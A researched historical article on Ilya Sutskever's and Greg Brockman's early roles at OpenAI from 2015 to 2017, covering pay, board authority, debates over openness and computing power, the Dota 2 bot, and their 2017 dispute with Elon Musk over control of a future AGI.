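# Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman as OpenAI's first research director and CTO, 2015–2017

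## The two posts and what each involved

OpenAI, the artificial intelligence company that makes ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its co-chairs were Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, and Sam Altman, president of the startup funder Y Combinator. Under them, Ilya Sutskever was research director and Greg Brockman was chief technology officer (CTO). Sutskever had studied under Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto, where the two of them and Alex Krizhevsky built the 2012 image-recognition network that turned much of the field towards deep learning. Sutskever then became a researcher at Google. Brockman had been CTO of the payments company Stripe, which, by his own account, he helped build from 4 employees to 250.

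The laboratory's long-term aim was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work. It was a nonprofit, so it had no owners and had to use its money for its stated public purpose. In 2017 the founders discussed moving some or all of the work into a "B-corp", their loose name for a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. Musk left the board in February 2018, and in August 2024 he filed a federal lawsuit, *Musk v. Altman*, over what had happened to the nonprofit.

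Much of the founders' private correspondence is public because of that lawsuit. Musk's side filed many of the emails with the court as evidence, and OpenAI published others on its website in March and December 2024 to answer him. Each side chose what suited it, so the tax returns and state filings are a useful check, because OpenAI wrote them years before anyone sued.

### The announcement and its draft

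Brockman and Sutskever put their names to the announcement of 11 December 2015, and they spent one sentence on each post. OpenAI (2015) introduced Sutskever as "one of the world experts in machine learning" and Brockman as "formerly the CTO of Stripe". The text has nothing on what either man would do or whom he would answer to. It has more on the organisation. OpenAI would "build value for everyone rather than shareholders", and its funders had committed $1 billion, of which it expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years. (Contributions in 2016 came to $13.8 million.)

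YC Research's *Introducing YC AI*, an earlier draft that Brockman sent to Musk on 22 November, describes the laboratory as the first group inside Y Combinator's research arm. Sutskever and Brockman already hold the same two posts, in almost the same words, but Musk and Altman appear only as advisers, and the funding is "more than $100M". The draft is also franker about the goal, which it gives as "to build beneficial AGI". The final version leaves out the term AGI and refers to "human-level AI" instead. The draft also commits the laboratory to sharing its work freely "with an exception for safety".

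Musk was behind at least two of the changes. He told Brockman that $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He said they should announce $1 billion, and that he would cover whatever the other donors did not. He had already told Altman that the laboratory should be independent of Y Combinator. On 8 December he and Altman exchanged versions of the opening paragraphs, and Musk remarked that the whole point of the release was to attract talent: "Not sure Greg totally gets that." This was a little unfair, since Brockman's covering note in November had put the research community first, and Musk himself had asked for more appeal to the general public.

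One word has changed since publication. Conn (2015) posted a copy for the Future of Life Institute on the same day, in *OpenAI Announced*. In that copy, the founders wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". On OpenAI's own page, the sentence now ends at "as possible".

### Building the laboratory

In *#define CTO*, Brockman recalled that while at Stripe he had asked about twenty CTOs and heads of engineering to describe their jobs. He expected to find chief architects but found only one, and nearly all the others saw themselves as facilitators. By then he had hired a vice-president of engineering to keep up with a growing team. After handing over recruiting and weekly one-to-one meetings, he slowly realised that his own role had been almost entirely the vice-president's job, and he eventually went back to writing code.

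About two years later Brockman wrote a sequel, "#define CTO OpenAI", in which he traced the laboratory to a dinner in August 2015 with Musk, Altman, Sutskever and a few others. He and Altman then began to assemble a team. They lacked "an AI technical visionary", and Brockman did not claim to be one. In a later post he admitted that for OpenAI's first three years he had dreamed of becoming a machine learning expert but "made little progress towards that goal". He thought he could contribute most by writing code that made the researchers effective.

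The emails from the first months show Brockman doing less coding and much of the work he had handed over at Stripe. He drafted the announcement and sent out the offer letters, which had a salary of $175,000 in the template. In March 2016, when a fact-checker from *Wired* sent him questions about OpenAI's philosophy, he showed Musk his answers before sending them.

Pay gave him the most trouble, because he was bidding against some of the richest companies in the world. On the morning of the launch Altman told Musk that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, was about to make large counteroffers to everyone on the team, and he proposed raises of $100,000 to $200,000 a year. According to an email Brockman wrote in February 2016, OpenAI raised every founding member's salary by $100,000 the day after the launch and asked each of them for a personal promise to ignore all counteroffers. The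 same email has his notes on the competition:

- Facebook's AI laboratory had verbally offered Wojciech Zaremba, one of the founding team, about $1.25 million a year.
- Andrew Tulloch, whom OpenAI was trying to hire, was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook, much of it in stock.
- Ian Goodfellow, another target, was getting $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock at Google.

Brockman wanted a mostly flat salary scale but was unsure he could keep it given these numbers. "I don't yet feel comfortable making decisions here on my own," he told Musk and Altman. Musk answered within a day, "Let's go higher," and Brockman said he would settle the specifics with Altman. Brockman ran recruitment as CTO, but he took the question of pay, on which recruitment depended, to the co-chairs. Goodfellow joined, and OpenAI's 2016 tax return, republished in full on the site Siviq, shows that he received a bonus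 of $600,000, exactly the yearly stock he had been getting at Google.

### Directing research

The most important recruit was Sutskever, who accepted only on launch day. Musk asked Altman that day whether Sutskever had "come back with a solid yes". At 12:15, with the announcement due at 1:30, Altman replied that Sutskever had just given his word.

Musk and Brockman gave competing accounts at the 2026 trial of who persuaded Sutskever to join OpenAI. Musk testified that he had played a central part. Brockman, a defendant, told the court that he had been in the middle of the effort, Local News Matters reported. Both men had reasons to want the credit. The launch-day emails show that Musk cared a great deal, since he offered to telephone anyone who was still uncertain, but they do not settle the dispute.

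Sutskever's daily work as research director is less well documented than Brockman's. OpenAI told the tax authorities that in 2016 it had established its research team, set initial goals and chosen its first major projects, work one would expect a research director to lead. It also listed a handful of papers, a safety team and the first release of OpenAI Gym. Brockman counts Gym, a toolkit for testing learning algorithms, among his own projects. In the emails, Sutskever is the one who replies on technical subjects. When Musk wrote in February 2016 that getting machines to grasp concepts "doesn't sound super hard", Sutskever told him that concepts alone would not produce AI and that other problems would remain. He also replied to an outside critic's worries about publishing AI research.

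Joshua Achiam, a colleague, gave the clearest description of how the two jobs fitted together. He testified that Brockman and Sutskever were the "main leaders" of the early laboratory, according to *Achiam talked about the roles of Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever* (2026), a courtroom update from The Verge. He called Brockman the "engineering workhorse" who pushed to build large systems for training AI, and Sutskever a "scientific visionary" who talked about football fields of silicon chips. Achiam joined only in 2017, so he could not have seen the first year, but his account matches Brockman's own essay, written long before the lawsuit.

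The two posts differed most in pay. The table uses the tax-return figures in ProPublica's *Openai Inc* and omits benefits, which were small.

| Year | Sutskever | Brockman |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Research director, $1,900,000 | CTO, $175,000 |
| 2017 | Research director, $748,908 | Director and CTO, $264,201 |
| 2018 | Research director, $175,000 | Director and CTO, $175,000 |

In 2016 Sutskever received a salary of $900,000 and a bonus of $1 million. With benefits, his pay came to more than a quarter of everything OpenAI spent on its 52 employees that year. The figure became public in April 2018, when Metz (2018), in *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations*, reported it as a rare glimpse of what such people are paid. In his February 2016 email, Brockman listed himself, Sutskever and Trevor Blackwell as "special cases" outside the normal scale. Sutskever was evidently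 paid above that scale and Brockman below it. John Schulman, an ordinary member of the founding team, received $275,000 in 2016, which was the founding salary after the raise, while Brockman received the original $175,000.

### Who held legal authority

Neither title carried any legal power over OpenAI. Altman's first plan had deliberately separated running the team from governing the laboratory. In June 2015 he suggested to Musk that five people should govern it: the two of them, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. He added that whoever ran the team "probably shouldn't be on the governance board", and Musk agreed.

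By 20 November Altman had changed his mind about Sutskever and proposed a board of himself, Musk and Sutskever, who would elect two outsiders by majority vote. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released "any technology that potentially compromises the safety of humanity", and the researchers' employment contracts would refer to the rule. Under this plan the research director, but not the CTO, would have had one of the first three votes on whether to release such technology.

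OpenAI published that exchange in December 2024, mainly for Musk's reply. He had objected to the structure and thought "a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit" (an ordinary company beside a charity) would probably be better. OpenAI cites this as evidence that Musk was open to a for-profit from the start, whereas Musk argues that the founders promised him a nonprofit.

The founders did not carry out the plan as Altman described it. OpenAI's bylaws, which took effect on 4 January 2016 and are attached to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's attorney general, contain no clause about dangerous technology. They gave all of the corporation's powers to a board of one to seven directors, each with one vote. The sitting directors elected new ones and could remove any director without giving a reason. The bylaws required a president, a secretary and a treasurer. The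 board could choose to add other officers, such as a research director or a CTO, and could dismiss any officer at will.

Sutskever did not get his board seat at the start either. The registration form, which the attorney general's office received on 28 August 2017, lists three directors: Musk, Altman and Chris Clark, OpenAI's chief operating officer. Jonathan Levy, the lawyer who had signed the incorporation papers, was secretary and treasurer. ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* counts four founding directors, based on OpenAI's 2016 application for tax exemption. OpenAI's 2016 tax return also lists four directors, probably Musk, Altman, Clark and Levy, but reports five voting members elsewhere. Nothing in these filings places Sutskever or Brockman on the board in 2016.

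In the same return, OpenAI estimated that Musk worked three hours a week, Altman five, and Brockman and Sutskever forty each. Brockman and Sutskever had no votes, unlike Musk and Altman.

That changed at some point in 2017. The date matters because in September of that year the two men challenged Musk and Altman over who would control an AGI. The August form is weak evidence that they had not yet joined the board by then. It could have been out of date when it arrived, since it omits Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, whom OpenAI listed as a director for 2017. The 2017 tax return lists Brockman as "Director/CTO", but such returns cover anyone who served during the year, so he could have joined before or after September. Sutskever's status is less clear, because a "research director" might also have held a board seat. Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, which reproduces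 the 2018 return, marks eight people as directors, and on the most likely reading both men are among them.

Brockman's testimony also suggests that he and Sutskever had votes. Lopatto (2026), covering the trial for The Verge, reported that Brockman, Altman and Sutskever had discussed removing Musk from the board, and that Brockman and Sutskever decided against it. The two might have joined that discussion as employees without votes, but it would be odd for the decision to rest with them.

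Musk could influence how Sutskever and Brockman spent their time without a board vote. OpenAI, writing in its own defence, has said that he asked for help in early 2017 with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and that they and two colleagues spent "significant time" on it.

### Later titles

By March 2019, when OpenAI set up a for-profit arm, Brockman was chairman as well as CTO and Sutskever was chief scientist, though the tax returns listed Sutskever as research director until 2021. Brockman became president in May 2022, a new role that OpenAI (2022) described as a mix of coding and company strategy. He was still president when Stratechery interviewed him in September 2026 (*An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*). Sutskever took part in the board's brief removal of Altman in November 2023. Fortune (2024) reported that he left the following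 May for his own laboratory, Safe Superintelligence.

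## What they argued about openness and computing power

OpenAI's December 2015 announcement encouraged its researchers to publish their work. Three weeks later, Sutskever told Musk he expected the laboratory to become less open. Early in 2016 he ranked computing power below good ideas, but by the summer of 2017 he was asking for eight times as many chips.

### Sharing the science and sharing the benefits

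On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote to Musk to complain about interviews in which OpenAI's founders had praised open-sourcing AI, or publishing the code for anyone to use. Hassabis thought this would not solve the safety problem and might be dangerous. He linked to the Slate Star Codex blog post "Should AI Be Open?". OpenAI blacked out his name when it first published the exchange, but Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reprinted a copy from the lawsuit that shows it. Musk passed the message on, Sutskever answered within the hour, and Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

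Sutskever restated the post's argument in his answer. The argument assumes that AI would go very quickly from roughly human level to far beyond human ability, a "hard takeoff", and that safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI. If both are true and OpenAI publishes everything, someone unscrupulous with an "overwhelming amount of hardware" can take the research, skip the safety work and be the first to build superhuman AI. In a slow takeoff other people would have time to respond, and if safe AI were just as easy to build, no one would gain by skipping the safety work.

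Sutskever argued that OpenAI should "start being less open" as AI came nearer. He said the laboratory's name meant that everyone would benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, because it helped with recruitment.

Sutskever did not say how likely he thought a hard takeoff was, although his conclusion depends on it. He also treated the science as one thing to share or withhold, but publishing a method for making AI safe would reduce the problem he was worried about, that safe AI might be harder to build than unsafe AI. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016) considered different forms of openness separately. If a laboratory shares only the benefits of AI and keeps the science to itself, everyone else depends on its goodwill for their share.

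OpenAI told the public most of this in softer words. Its announcement omitted the safety exception that had been in the earlier draft. But the research team soon took questions on Reddit, probably on 9 January, and Futurism reprinted the answers. Sutskever defined "Open" almost exactly as he had for Musk. He added that if OpenAI ever discovered something that made it easy to build something malicious, it would be "extremely thoughtful" about how to distribute it. Brockman said that only the mission was fixed and "everything else is a tactic", and that safety would come first in an irreconcilable conflict. An ethics committee, with Musk and Altman as its first members, would help judge such cases.

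In March 2016 Brockman drafted much the same answer for *Wired*'s fact-checker. He wrote that giving research away was best in the short term, but that it might later be better "not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". Musk approved the wording. *Wired*'s profile, published in April, reported that OpenAI might not open-source everything it produced.

In public, both men presented openness as good for the world but said secrecy might become necessary, so an attentive outsider could have known that the openness was provisional. Sutskever told Musk, but not the public, that he expected OpenAI to become less open and that he valued openness in the meantime as a way to hire people.

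Brockman's other draft answer for *Wired* is hard to reconcile with Sutskever's email. He argued that if many AI agents had "about the same capabilities", they could keep any one bad actor in check. That works only if no one gets far ahead, as someone would in a hard takeoff. It also requires many people to know how to build capable AI, and Sutskever proposed to stop sharing that knowledge. Brockman did tell the magazine that he would not claim to have all the answers.

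OpenAI (2024) later quoted the openness email against Musk, as evidence that he had understood the mission did not require open-sourcing AGI. The quotation in the main text stops just before the words about recruitment. At the 2026 trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo argued that the founding charter required OpenAI to open-source its technology, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reported. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt told jurors there was no record of a promise to Musk to open-source everything, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The jury decided the case on a time limit and never reached the question. Musk's "Yup" is good evidence for OpenAI about what he knew, but it doesn't show what other donors or new recruits understood.

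### From key ideas to large experiments

In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that "we can't build AI today because we lack key ideas". He said that top people produced such ideas and that massive clusters of computers, though well worth having, "play a less important role". He acknowledged that computers might also be too slow, "but we can't tell". Andrej Karpathy, another founding member, had similarly replied on Reddit, when asked what he would do with a graphics card from the far future, that he would still lack the data and algorithms to make much use of it.

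In an email on 12 June 2017, Sutskever wrote that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly. In December 2024, OpenAI released this email and a longer one from 12 July 2017 to support its case that it had needed far more money than donors would give.

Sutskever's explanation was a recent technical change. A laboratory can use a cluster to run many separate experiments at once, or use the whole cluster for one. For years only separate experiments had been practical. Sutskever thought running more of them gave little advantage, which was why a university could still compete with Google. Engineers speed up a single experiment by dividing each batch of training examples among many GPUs (graphics chips, which also suit neural networks), which pool their results before the next step. More chips require bigger batches, and many researchers believed that big batches would spoil the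 training. Facebook had just trained an image-recognition network on 256 GPUs with almost no loss of efficiency. Szymon Sidor, an OpenAI researcher, said in Y Combinator's *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros* (2017) that Facebook had done it by going back to a basic problem and fixing the bugs.

Sutskever estimated that a laboratory could now run an experiment 100 times bigger than one machine could handle, in about the same time. The smallest competitive cluster had therefore grown by a factor of 10 to 100. He had worked on this kind of scaling himself. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which he wrote with four colleagues, presents a training method that more than a thousand processors could share. Using this method, a simulated humanoid learned to walk in ten minutes.

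Sutskever added in the July email that AI breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took 7–10 days to train. He argued that researchers cannot keep all the details of a longer experiment in their heads, and that if an experiment runs shorter, they use a bigger model. The length of a run therefore stays about the same, and the speed of the hardware determines how big a model anyone will try. He compared this to physics, where no amount of cleverness can make up for a particle accelerator that is too small. He still thought several key ideas were missing, including how a system could use what it knew about one thing to learn another, but he now expected people to find them if they had enough hardware.

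That last step is the weakest, because he listed no breakthroughs, and researchers who always stop after ten days will never see one that takes longer. OpenAI soon broke the rule itself. Vanian (2019) reported that the company spent ten months training its systems for the video game Dota 2. Its engineers had found that they could alter a training run in progress, which Brockman called "surgery", instead of restarting for each new idea.

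Sutskever gave jurors a simpler reason in 2026, testifying that AI needs a big computer because "the brain is a big computer" (O'Brien, 2026, *Could anything but profit steer AI?*). In the 2017 emails, he mentioned the brain only to explain why neural networks suit parallel chips. His 2017 argument, about how fast researchers can learn from experiments, is more specific and easier to check.

### Dota 2 and self-play

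In Dota 2, two teams of five fight for control of a map, though it can also be played one-on-one. OpenAI's bot learned by playing against copies of itself, using reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. Sutskever called this self-play "magical" and a key path to AGI. The opponent is always about as good as the player, so the challenge rises as the player improves. Simple rules can produce very complex strategies, and he thought the pressure to become more intelligent had no upper limit.

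The bot improved quickly. According to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), in early June it beat a tester rated above only about 15% of players. On 8 July it barely won its first game against a semi-professional. On 10 August it beat Sumail, the top one-on-one player, 6–0, and the next day it beat the former world champion Dendi on stage. OpenAI presented this as proof of what self-play could do "given sufficient compute". But it also credited new features and better algorithms, so the wins do not show how much the computing power contributed.

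The bot also had gaps that self-play had not filled. A professional player called Pajkatt beat it that week by buying an item, the magic wand, unusually early. The bot had never encountered this tactic because the item was not on the list of purchases its programmers had given it. They added it, and the bot learned to handle the tactic through more self-play. OpenAI then let visitors at the tournament try to beat the bot by any means, and they played more than 1,000 games. Some won by luring a long column of computer-controlled soldiers around the map until the bot's tower fell. This is a limit on Sutskever's "without bound", since self-play prepares a system only for situations that it and its copies get into.

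OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017) announced that the bot had learned "from scratch by self-play" and without imitation learning. Three months later, Brockman said he had used recordings of expert games to train a model that imitated how people block their own soldiers at the start of a match, which he called "my one machine learning contribution to the project". A colleague then improved the model with reinforcement learning. If the tournament bot used that model, as he implied, the announcement was slightly overstated.

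Everything else Brockman did on Dota was engineering. He got the game running in the cloud, broke its 17 gigabytes of files into pieces that OpenAI's systems could store, and translated a hand-coded bot from one programming language to another without needing to understand its tactics. Researchers could then use Dota like any other task in the Gym toolkit. *OpenAI Gym* (2016), on which Brockman was first author, sets out the common format, in which an algorithm sends an action and gets back an observation and a reward. This lets researchers try the same algorithm on many tasks without rewriting it. Sidor said engineering took up nearly all of the Dota team's time. A colleague had spent about three months writing the hand-coded bot, and the first learning bot beat it after a week or two of work.

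Sutskever warned in June 2017 that the five-player game would need experiments at least ten times larger than the one-on-one version, which was using more than 1,000 processor cores. His estimate was too cautious, as The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) reported that the five-player system was using 128,000 cores and 256 GPUs on Google's cloud a year later. Musk's lawyers have claimed he deserves some credit for the project's computing power. According to PC Gamer, they said he called Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, to get it at a discount. That account fits the 2017 bot better than the five-player system, since OpenAI thanked Microsoft's cloud service in August 2017.

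### How the forecasts turned out

The two 2017 emails contain several predictions with dates. One concerned adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly to fool an AI system.

| Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Solve one-on-one Dota 2 | July 2017 | About a month late |
| "Completely solve" adversarial examples | August 2017 | Missed; in 2018 researchers broke most of the new defences they examined |
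| Robot hand solves a Rubik's cube, spins a pen or spins a pair of balls | December 2017 | OpenAI's robot hand solved a cube in October 2019 |
| Robotics "completely solved" | July 2020 | Missed; OpenAI had closed its robotics team by 2021 |
| AI solves a long-standing unproven theorem | July 2020 | Missed, but AI has done it since |
| AI consistently wins programming contests | July 2020 | Missed; in September 2025 OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems from the world university finals |
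| Convincing chatbots, but none that pass the Turing test | July 2020 | Close; GPT-3 appeared in June 2020 and ChatGPT in November 2022 |

Sutskever was usually right about the direction of progress but expected it too soon, by a month for Dota and by about five years for programming contests. His worst prediction was about robotics.

He also expected deep learning hardware to become ten times faster every year for four or five years. That implied a thousandfold gain from 2017 to 2020, but Nvidia's leading data-centre chip of 2020 was about two and a half times as fast as its 2017 predecessor at the main arithmetic of neural networks. Laboratories got most of their extra computing power by buying more chips. His error strengthened his case for raising money, because OpenAI could not wait for chips to get cheap.

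His boldest forecast was that in as little as four years, an overnight experiment might use enough computing power to produce AGI, given the right algorithm. He wrote that finding that algorithm would take another two to four years of experiments in a competitive simulation, which would put AGI between 2023 and 2025. By then, the leading systems had learned mainly from text, not from competing in simulated worlds. In November 2017, Brockman had pointed to an early sign of what models could learn from text. OpenAI had trained a model to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and it had learned to distinguish praise from complaint without being told to. A slightly smaller model had not. Brockman said nobody knew what a larger one would do "because we can't run those models yet".

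### What Sutskever asked for in July 2017

Sutskever wanted OpenAI to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible. He estimated that the extra 4,400 would cost at most $12 million, or about $2,700 each, with running costs of $5–6 million over the next year. The total of up to $18 million was more than all the contributions OpenAI had received in 2016. He also wanted OpenAI to grow from 55 staff to 80 by January 2018, 120 a year later and 200 by January 2020, because it was short of "smart people trying out ideas".

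With 80 staff and 5,000 GPUs, OpenAI would have had about 60 GPUs per person instead of 11. Sutskever believed that DeepMind allowed its researchers about 50 each for one line of work, so OpenAI would have been roughly level by that measure. It would still have been far behind Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory, which he thought had around 100,000. After meeting Musk the next day, Brockman texted Musk's liaison, Shivon Zilis, that on GPUs Musk had "said do what we need to do".

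Sutskever also wrote, without explaining why, that there was "reason to believe" AGI would ultimately take less than $10 billion in hardware. That was more than 800 times the cost of the purchase he was proposing, and he expected spending to grow exponentially every year. Microsoft alone invested $13 billion in OpenAI between 2019 and 2023, though not all of that paid for hardware.

Sutskever wanted OpenAI to do more than catch up. He wanted it to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", perhaps through exclusive access to chips from the startup Cerebras, and so have a real chance of "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". In January 2016 he had warned Musk about the danger of an unscrupulous person with overwhelming hardware. Eighteen months later he wanted OpenAI to have that kind of hardware, which made it much more important who controlled OpenAI.

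## The September 2017 email on who would control an AGI

The hardware Sutskever wanted would require money from investors, and a nonprofit has no shares to sell them. From July 2017, he, Brockman, Musk and Altman negotiated over a for-profit company that could raise the money. The talks ended on 20 September, minutes after Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that the planned company would let him become a dictator if he chose to.

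### Agreeing on a for-profit

In his text to Zilis after the 13 July meeting, Brockman also reported that Musk thought a nonprofit had been right early on but "may not be the right one now". Brockman said that he and Sutskever agreed. A week later Musk forwarded a news article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and called it "maybe another reason to change course". Brockman replied with a three-stage plan for a research nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit doing AI research and hardware from 2018, and finally a "government project", with two question marks in place of a date. On the night of 11 August, after OpenAI's bot had won at Dota 2, Musk wrote to the other three that it was time for the next step and called the win "the triggering event".

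According to notes of a call that September, Musk said the change would be his top priority in the coming weeks. He wanted something "essentially philanthropic" that was also a B-corp or an ordinary company, and he wanted the nonprofit to survive "in some form". Sutskever preferred a new company bound to the mission over an ordinary company beside the nonprofit, because the ordinary company would not be "beholden" to it. Musk's lawyers quoted only the words about philanthropy in a court filing, and OpenAI published the longer passage in response in January 2026. On 15 September, Musk's wealth manager, Jared Birchall, registered a public benefit corporation named Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies.

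Ownership was harder to settle. Brockman was inclined toward an equal split, while Musk wanted a majority. In a text exchange between Brockman and Zilis on 4 September, one of them wrote that Musk "sounded fairly non-negotiable" about holding 50–60%. OpenAI attributes this message to Zilis, though transcriptions of the exchange differ. Zilis is the more likely author. One person mostly asked about Musk's proposal and the other explained it, and the one explaining referred to "your overrule provision", an idea that Brockman and Sutskever had put to Zilis a week earlier.

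OpenAI says Musk told the others on a call that he did not care about equity for himself but needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. Musk argued that he should get a large share because he was OpenAI's biggest backer. Altman testified in 2026 that Musk's proposals had frustrated him because they did not reflect the others' work, and that he had wanted to "stand up for Greg and Ilya".

Brockman told the jury that Musk stormed out of a meeting, probably in late August, after the others refused him absolute control. "I actually thought he was going to hit me," he said, according to The Nightly's *OpenAI executive Greg Brockman tells jury he feared Elon Musk*. Brockman was a defendant and was testifying almost nine years later. If his account is right, Musk had calmed down by 13 September, when Musk wrote that he was "really impressed with the quality of discussion" and had a good feeling about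 the deal.

### The terms they had asked for in August

Brockman and Sutskever had already explained their worries to Zilis over a weekend. She wrote them up as seven open questions and emailed them to Musk just after midnight on 28 August, adding that she was not advocating any of it.

They first asked whether Musk needed absolute control, or whether everyone else (Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and perhaps a wider board) could together overrule him in an extreme case. Their one fixed demand, which Zilis labelled "*The* non-negotiable", was an "ironclad agreement" that no one person would have absolute control of AGI if the company created it. Power would have to be distributed after the first two or three years, regardless of what had happened to the three of them by then.

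Zilis thought Sutskever and Brockman would accept Musk having nearly full control in the meantime if he spent five to ten hours a week on the company, and less control if he spent less time. She thought each of them might settle for a little more than a tenth of Musk's stake, though she called this the most ambiguous point. They also wanted a larger pool of shares for employees and to raise $200 million to $1 billion in the first round, since they expected the data centre alone to cost $100 million.

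Musk replied seven minutes later. "This is very annoying," he wrote. "Please encourage them to go start a company. I've had enough." He did not respond to any of the terms.

### Musk's board proposal

Musk sent Sutskever his own proposal at 12:40 a.m. on 13 September and copied Brockman. Sutskever, Brockman and Altman would hold three board seats if the common shareholders elected them. Musk would own a large majority of the first round of preferred stock, which would let him fill four more seats. In the version Brockman and Zilis had discussed nine days earlier, Musk would have had three seats or a quarter of the board, whichever was larger.

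Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company" but that "this will change quickly". OpenAI's commentary on the email quotes only the first half of that sentence, although the full email appears below the commentary.

Musk expected his share of the votes to fall as the board grew. He was aiming for 12 directors, and probably 16 if the board ended up "deciding the fate of the world". New lead investors, allies and some independent directors would get seats. With four votes out of 16, he would have 25%, which he called his minimum comfort level. No individual could join the board or be removed from it unless all but one of the existing directors agreed.

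| Directors | Musk's four seats as a share | Votes needed to add another director |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 57% | 6 |
| 8 | 50% | 7 |
| 9 | 44% | 8 |
| 12 | 33% | 11 |
| 16 | 25% | No further growth planned |

Under this rule, six of the seven directors would have had to approve an eighth, so any two could have stopped the board from growing. Musk would have lost his majority as soon as an eighth director joined, but any two of his four appointees could have prevented that. Sutskever, Brockman and Altman could also have blocked new directors, though they would have had little reason to unless they expected a candidate to side with Musk.

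This is an inference from Musk's wording, and he may not have intended it. He wrote late at night, said he was "super tired" and called the plan approximately right. He also wrote that if everyone else they had invited onto the board was against them, "we should probably lose". The rule would also have kept him from packing the board or removing the other three without some of their votes, but he would have won any vote that needed only a simple majority.

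Musk told jurors that his majority interest was meant to dilute quickly as more investors joined, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). Selling shares to investors would have reduced his stake in the company, but not his share of the board's votes unless the existing directors also approved the investors' nominees. His shares might have mattered later, because the texts of 4 September also raised the question of when the company would move to a "traditional board". Shareholders normally elect such a board, so if Musk had still owned more than half of the voting shares then, he could have chosen most of the directors.

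### The case against the deal

Sutskever sent the email, with the subject "Honest Thoughts", at 2:08 p.m. on 20 September, and signed it for himself and Brockman. He wrote that while considering their "final commitment" the day before, they had realised they had made a mistake. They had been careless in their thinking about "the implications of control for the world", because taking their own success seriously had seemed hubristic.

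Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that the structure offered him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They were describing what the structure allowed. Under his board rule, nothing would have forced him to give up his majority, although he could fairly have answered that he planned to end up with a quarter of the votes. "Absolute" was a slight exaggeration, because he could not have removed them from the board on his own.

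They also doubted that Musk would give up control voluntarily. He had said he did not want to control the final AGI, but the negotiation had shown them that control was "extremely important" to him. They cited his demand to be chief executive. Musk had told them he hated being a CEO, yet he needed the title so everyone would know he was in charge. This is thin evidence about what he would do years later, since a person can insist on running a company at the start and sincerely mean to step back. But their concern did not depend on Musk being insincere. They worried that he would keep control "despite current intent to the contrary", and anyone's intentions can change once a company is close to building something so powerful.

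A binding contract would have dealt with much of this worry. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reported Altman's testimony that Musk said he wanted control only in the early days but was unwilling to sign a contract saying so. Altman also said that when the others asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died, Musk answered that maybe he should pass it to his children. Altman was a defendant with an interest in this account, and OpenAI had published a similar one four months before he testified. Still, it fits the emails. Brockman and Sutskever had asked for an ironclad agreement in August, and Musk's September proposal had only a "rough target" for the size of the board and no date by which he would lose control. Musk's testimony about dilution does not rebut Altman's claim about the contract, because it concerns what Musk intended,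 and they were unwilling to rely on his intentions. OpenAI says Musk told them he needed full control because he had been "burned by not having it in the past".

Musk had also tried to reassure them that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, because once the company was on track to AGI it would be "much more important than any individual". Later events support their view of individuals, since OpenAI carried on after Musk left in 2018 and Sutskever in 2024. A threat to leave is much stronger when many people make it together. In November 2023, after the board had removed Altman, employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. The 2017 deal would have weakened that threat too, because it came with a non-solicit agreement, a promise not to recruit the organisation's staff after leaving.

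Finally, Sutskever and Brockman said they shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis could create "an AGI dictatorship" at DeepMind. They argued that it was therefore a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator, especially since they could create "some other structure" that avoided the possibility.

The largest gap in the email is that they did not describe that other structure, though they had ideas to draw on. Their August terms would have let a wider board overrule Musk and would have distributed power by a fixed date, and Brockman's July plan had ended with a government project. Musk might have rejected all of these, but without a concrete alternative, his only choices were his own plan and an open-ended discussion.

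They also did not weigh the risk of an all-powerful Musk against the risk of failing without him. They told him there was "no doubt" that their chance of success was greatest if they joined forces. If losing Musk's money had let DeepMind build AGI first, the dictatorship they feared might have come about anyway, under Hassabis. They could reasonably have believed that Musk was the greater danger or that they could find the money elsewhere, but they argued neither point.

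Their offer to Musk also fits poorly with their argument. They were willing to give up equity and "personal control", and to make themselves "easily firable", to keep working with him. If Musk could easily fire them, they would have been even less able to restrain him. They partly admitted this in a later paragraph, writing that Altman had been a "genuine counterbalance" to Musk in the nonprofit and that they were "much worse" at it.

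They also raised a smaller objection about the chip startup Cerebras. Sutskever suspected that Musk would want Tesla, rather than OpenAI, to buy it. Tesla had a duty to maximise its shareholders' returns, which could conflict with OpenAI's mission. This worry was separate from the fear of a dictator and would have applied even if Musk had been entirely trustworthy, because the duty was Tesla's.

### Questions for Altman, and an admission

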